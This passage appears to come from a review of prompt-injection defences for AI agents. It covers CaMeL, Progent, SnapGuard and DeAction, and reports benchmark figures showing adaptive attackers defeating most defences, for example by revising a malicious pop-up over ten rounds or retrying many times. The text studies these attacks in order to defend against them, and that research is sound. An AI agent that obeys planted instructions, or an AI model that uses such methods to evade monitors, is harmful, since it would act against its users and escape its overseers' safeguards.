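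These limits also make agents less useful. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as much text. Usefulness can fall much further when the agent cannot plan its steps in advance. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, found that all the defences it tested on GPT-4o sharply reduced task completion, and that most had low attack success rates because they blocked too much. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, although that figure comes from the designers of a competing defence.

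Nguyen and colleagues adapted the ideas behind both systems to agents that type free-form commands. Neither version measurably reduced attacks, and the Progent version cut one model's task completion from 71.5% to 25.5%. They limit this conclusion to their own adaptations. One likely reason for the failure is that an email tool has a separate recipient field that a rule can check, whereas a typed command can achieve the same effect in many ways.

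### A first independent test

By 2026 these systems were in much the same position as the twelve safeguards had been before Nasr and colleagues attacked them. Their main results came from fixed benchmarks, and their own designers had done most of the adaptive testing. Narisetty and colleagues therefore proposed a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and may optimise the planted text against the deployed system, disguise where data came from, trick the user into approving an action, or look for leaks. Testers record successful attacks, completed tasks, requests for approval and running costs.

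They have so far done a small part of it. They ran Progent with a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B) on three of AgentDojo's four applications, using eight user tasks from each, and repeated the whole test three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the policy.

| Defence and attack | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
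| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent stopped most attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

The adaptive result is weak evidence about Progent's limits. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard attack, so knowledge cannot make the best available attack weaker. A lower rate means the new attack was poor, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its disguise made the agent less likely to obey. Choosing the better attack for each application gives success rates of 3.7% for banking, 10.8% for Slack and 0% for office tasks, with an average of about 4.8%. The office tasks don't test the defence, because attacks on them failed even without it.

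Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the result preliminary. It has not been peer-reviewed, and they work for a company that develops agent-security tools. They have not yet tried an optimised attack or one that uses only permitted actions. The second would reveal more, since Progent is not claimed to stop it.

### Web agents and an attacker without the weights

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defences for agents that browse websites. Their adaptive attacker knows what a defence examines and how it decides, but has no access to its weights or gradients. The attacker controls a pop-up on the page and can revise it for up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the harmful action, such as downloading a file, before the defence raises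 an alarm.

They tested 10 defences on agents that see only the screen and 11 on agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average for both types of agent. But most of the defences had already failed against fixed attacks, which succeeded about 78% and 81% of the time. Knowing the defence mattered most where it had seemed to work:

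| Defence | Agent sees | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (detector) | Screen and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard (detector) | Screen only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense (examples in the prompt) | Screen only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the task) | Screen only | 60.9% | 88.3% |

Like Progent, DeAction checks actions, but its decisions come from a language model whose input includes the attacker's page. The benchmark did not cover fixed rules like Progent's.

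Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. The retrained detector stopped all the attacks, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. The comparison appears to use the fixed attack pages, so the detection rate does not show how the detector would do against an attacker who adapted to it.

The agents in the main tests used a small open model with eight billion parameters. Larger models may be harder to fool, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that even the most robust models it tested remained vulnerable to its strongest attacks.

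### Where the comparison with images weakens

Text has no agreed perturbation budget, or limit on how much of an input an attacker may change. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it. Someone who plants instructions on a web page can write the entire page. Someone attempting a jailbreak is slightly more constrained, because they still have to obtain the forbidden content, much as a spammer has to deliver the advertisement.

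An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the attacker's budget, because it depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 against adaptive prompt injections in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The single-attempt figure alone would greatly understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate for a hundred attempts would be about 99%, so some targets are much harder than others.

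Failed attacks are also weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images. PGD finds adversarial images more reliably than any person could, but Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable, and skilled people often outperform automated methods. A text defence that withstands all of its designer's automated attacks may still fail against a skilled person.

Certificates are also harder to transfer to language models, because they need a meaningful limit on how much an attacker can change the input. A proof that inserting up to five words never changes a model's decision would not cover an attacker who can write a page. A second difficulty is that "harmful" is harder to define than "labelled as a dog". Progent's guarantee avoids both difficulties because it concerns the tools an agent may use, whatever text the agent has read, but it therefore does not cover what the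 agent writes.

Unlike the maker of an image classifier that runs on a customer's phone, a company that runs a language model on its own servers can watch for accounts that keep probing the model, suspend them, and change the safeguards within days. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle if the monitoring works against people who know about it. It can make repeated attempts harder, which matters because an attacker is much more likely to succeed with a hundred attempts than with one.

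Monitoring helps less against prompt injection, because someone who plants text on a web page may never open an account with the provider. Attackers can also practise on a different system. Zhang and colleagues tried pages that had worked against one agent, unchanged, on two others with the same defences, and average success rates ranged from 84% to 95%. If a model's weights are public, its developer cannot monitor or patch the copies. A patch for a known attack has the same weakness as training on a fixed list, because the next attacker can study the patched system before choosing what to try.
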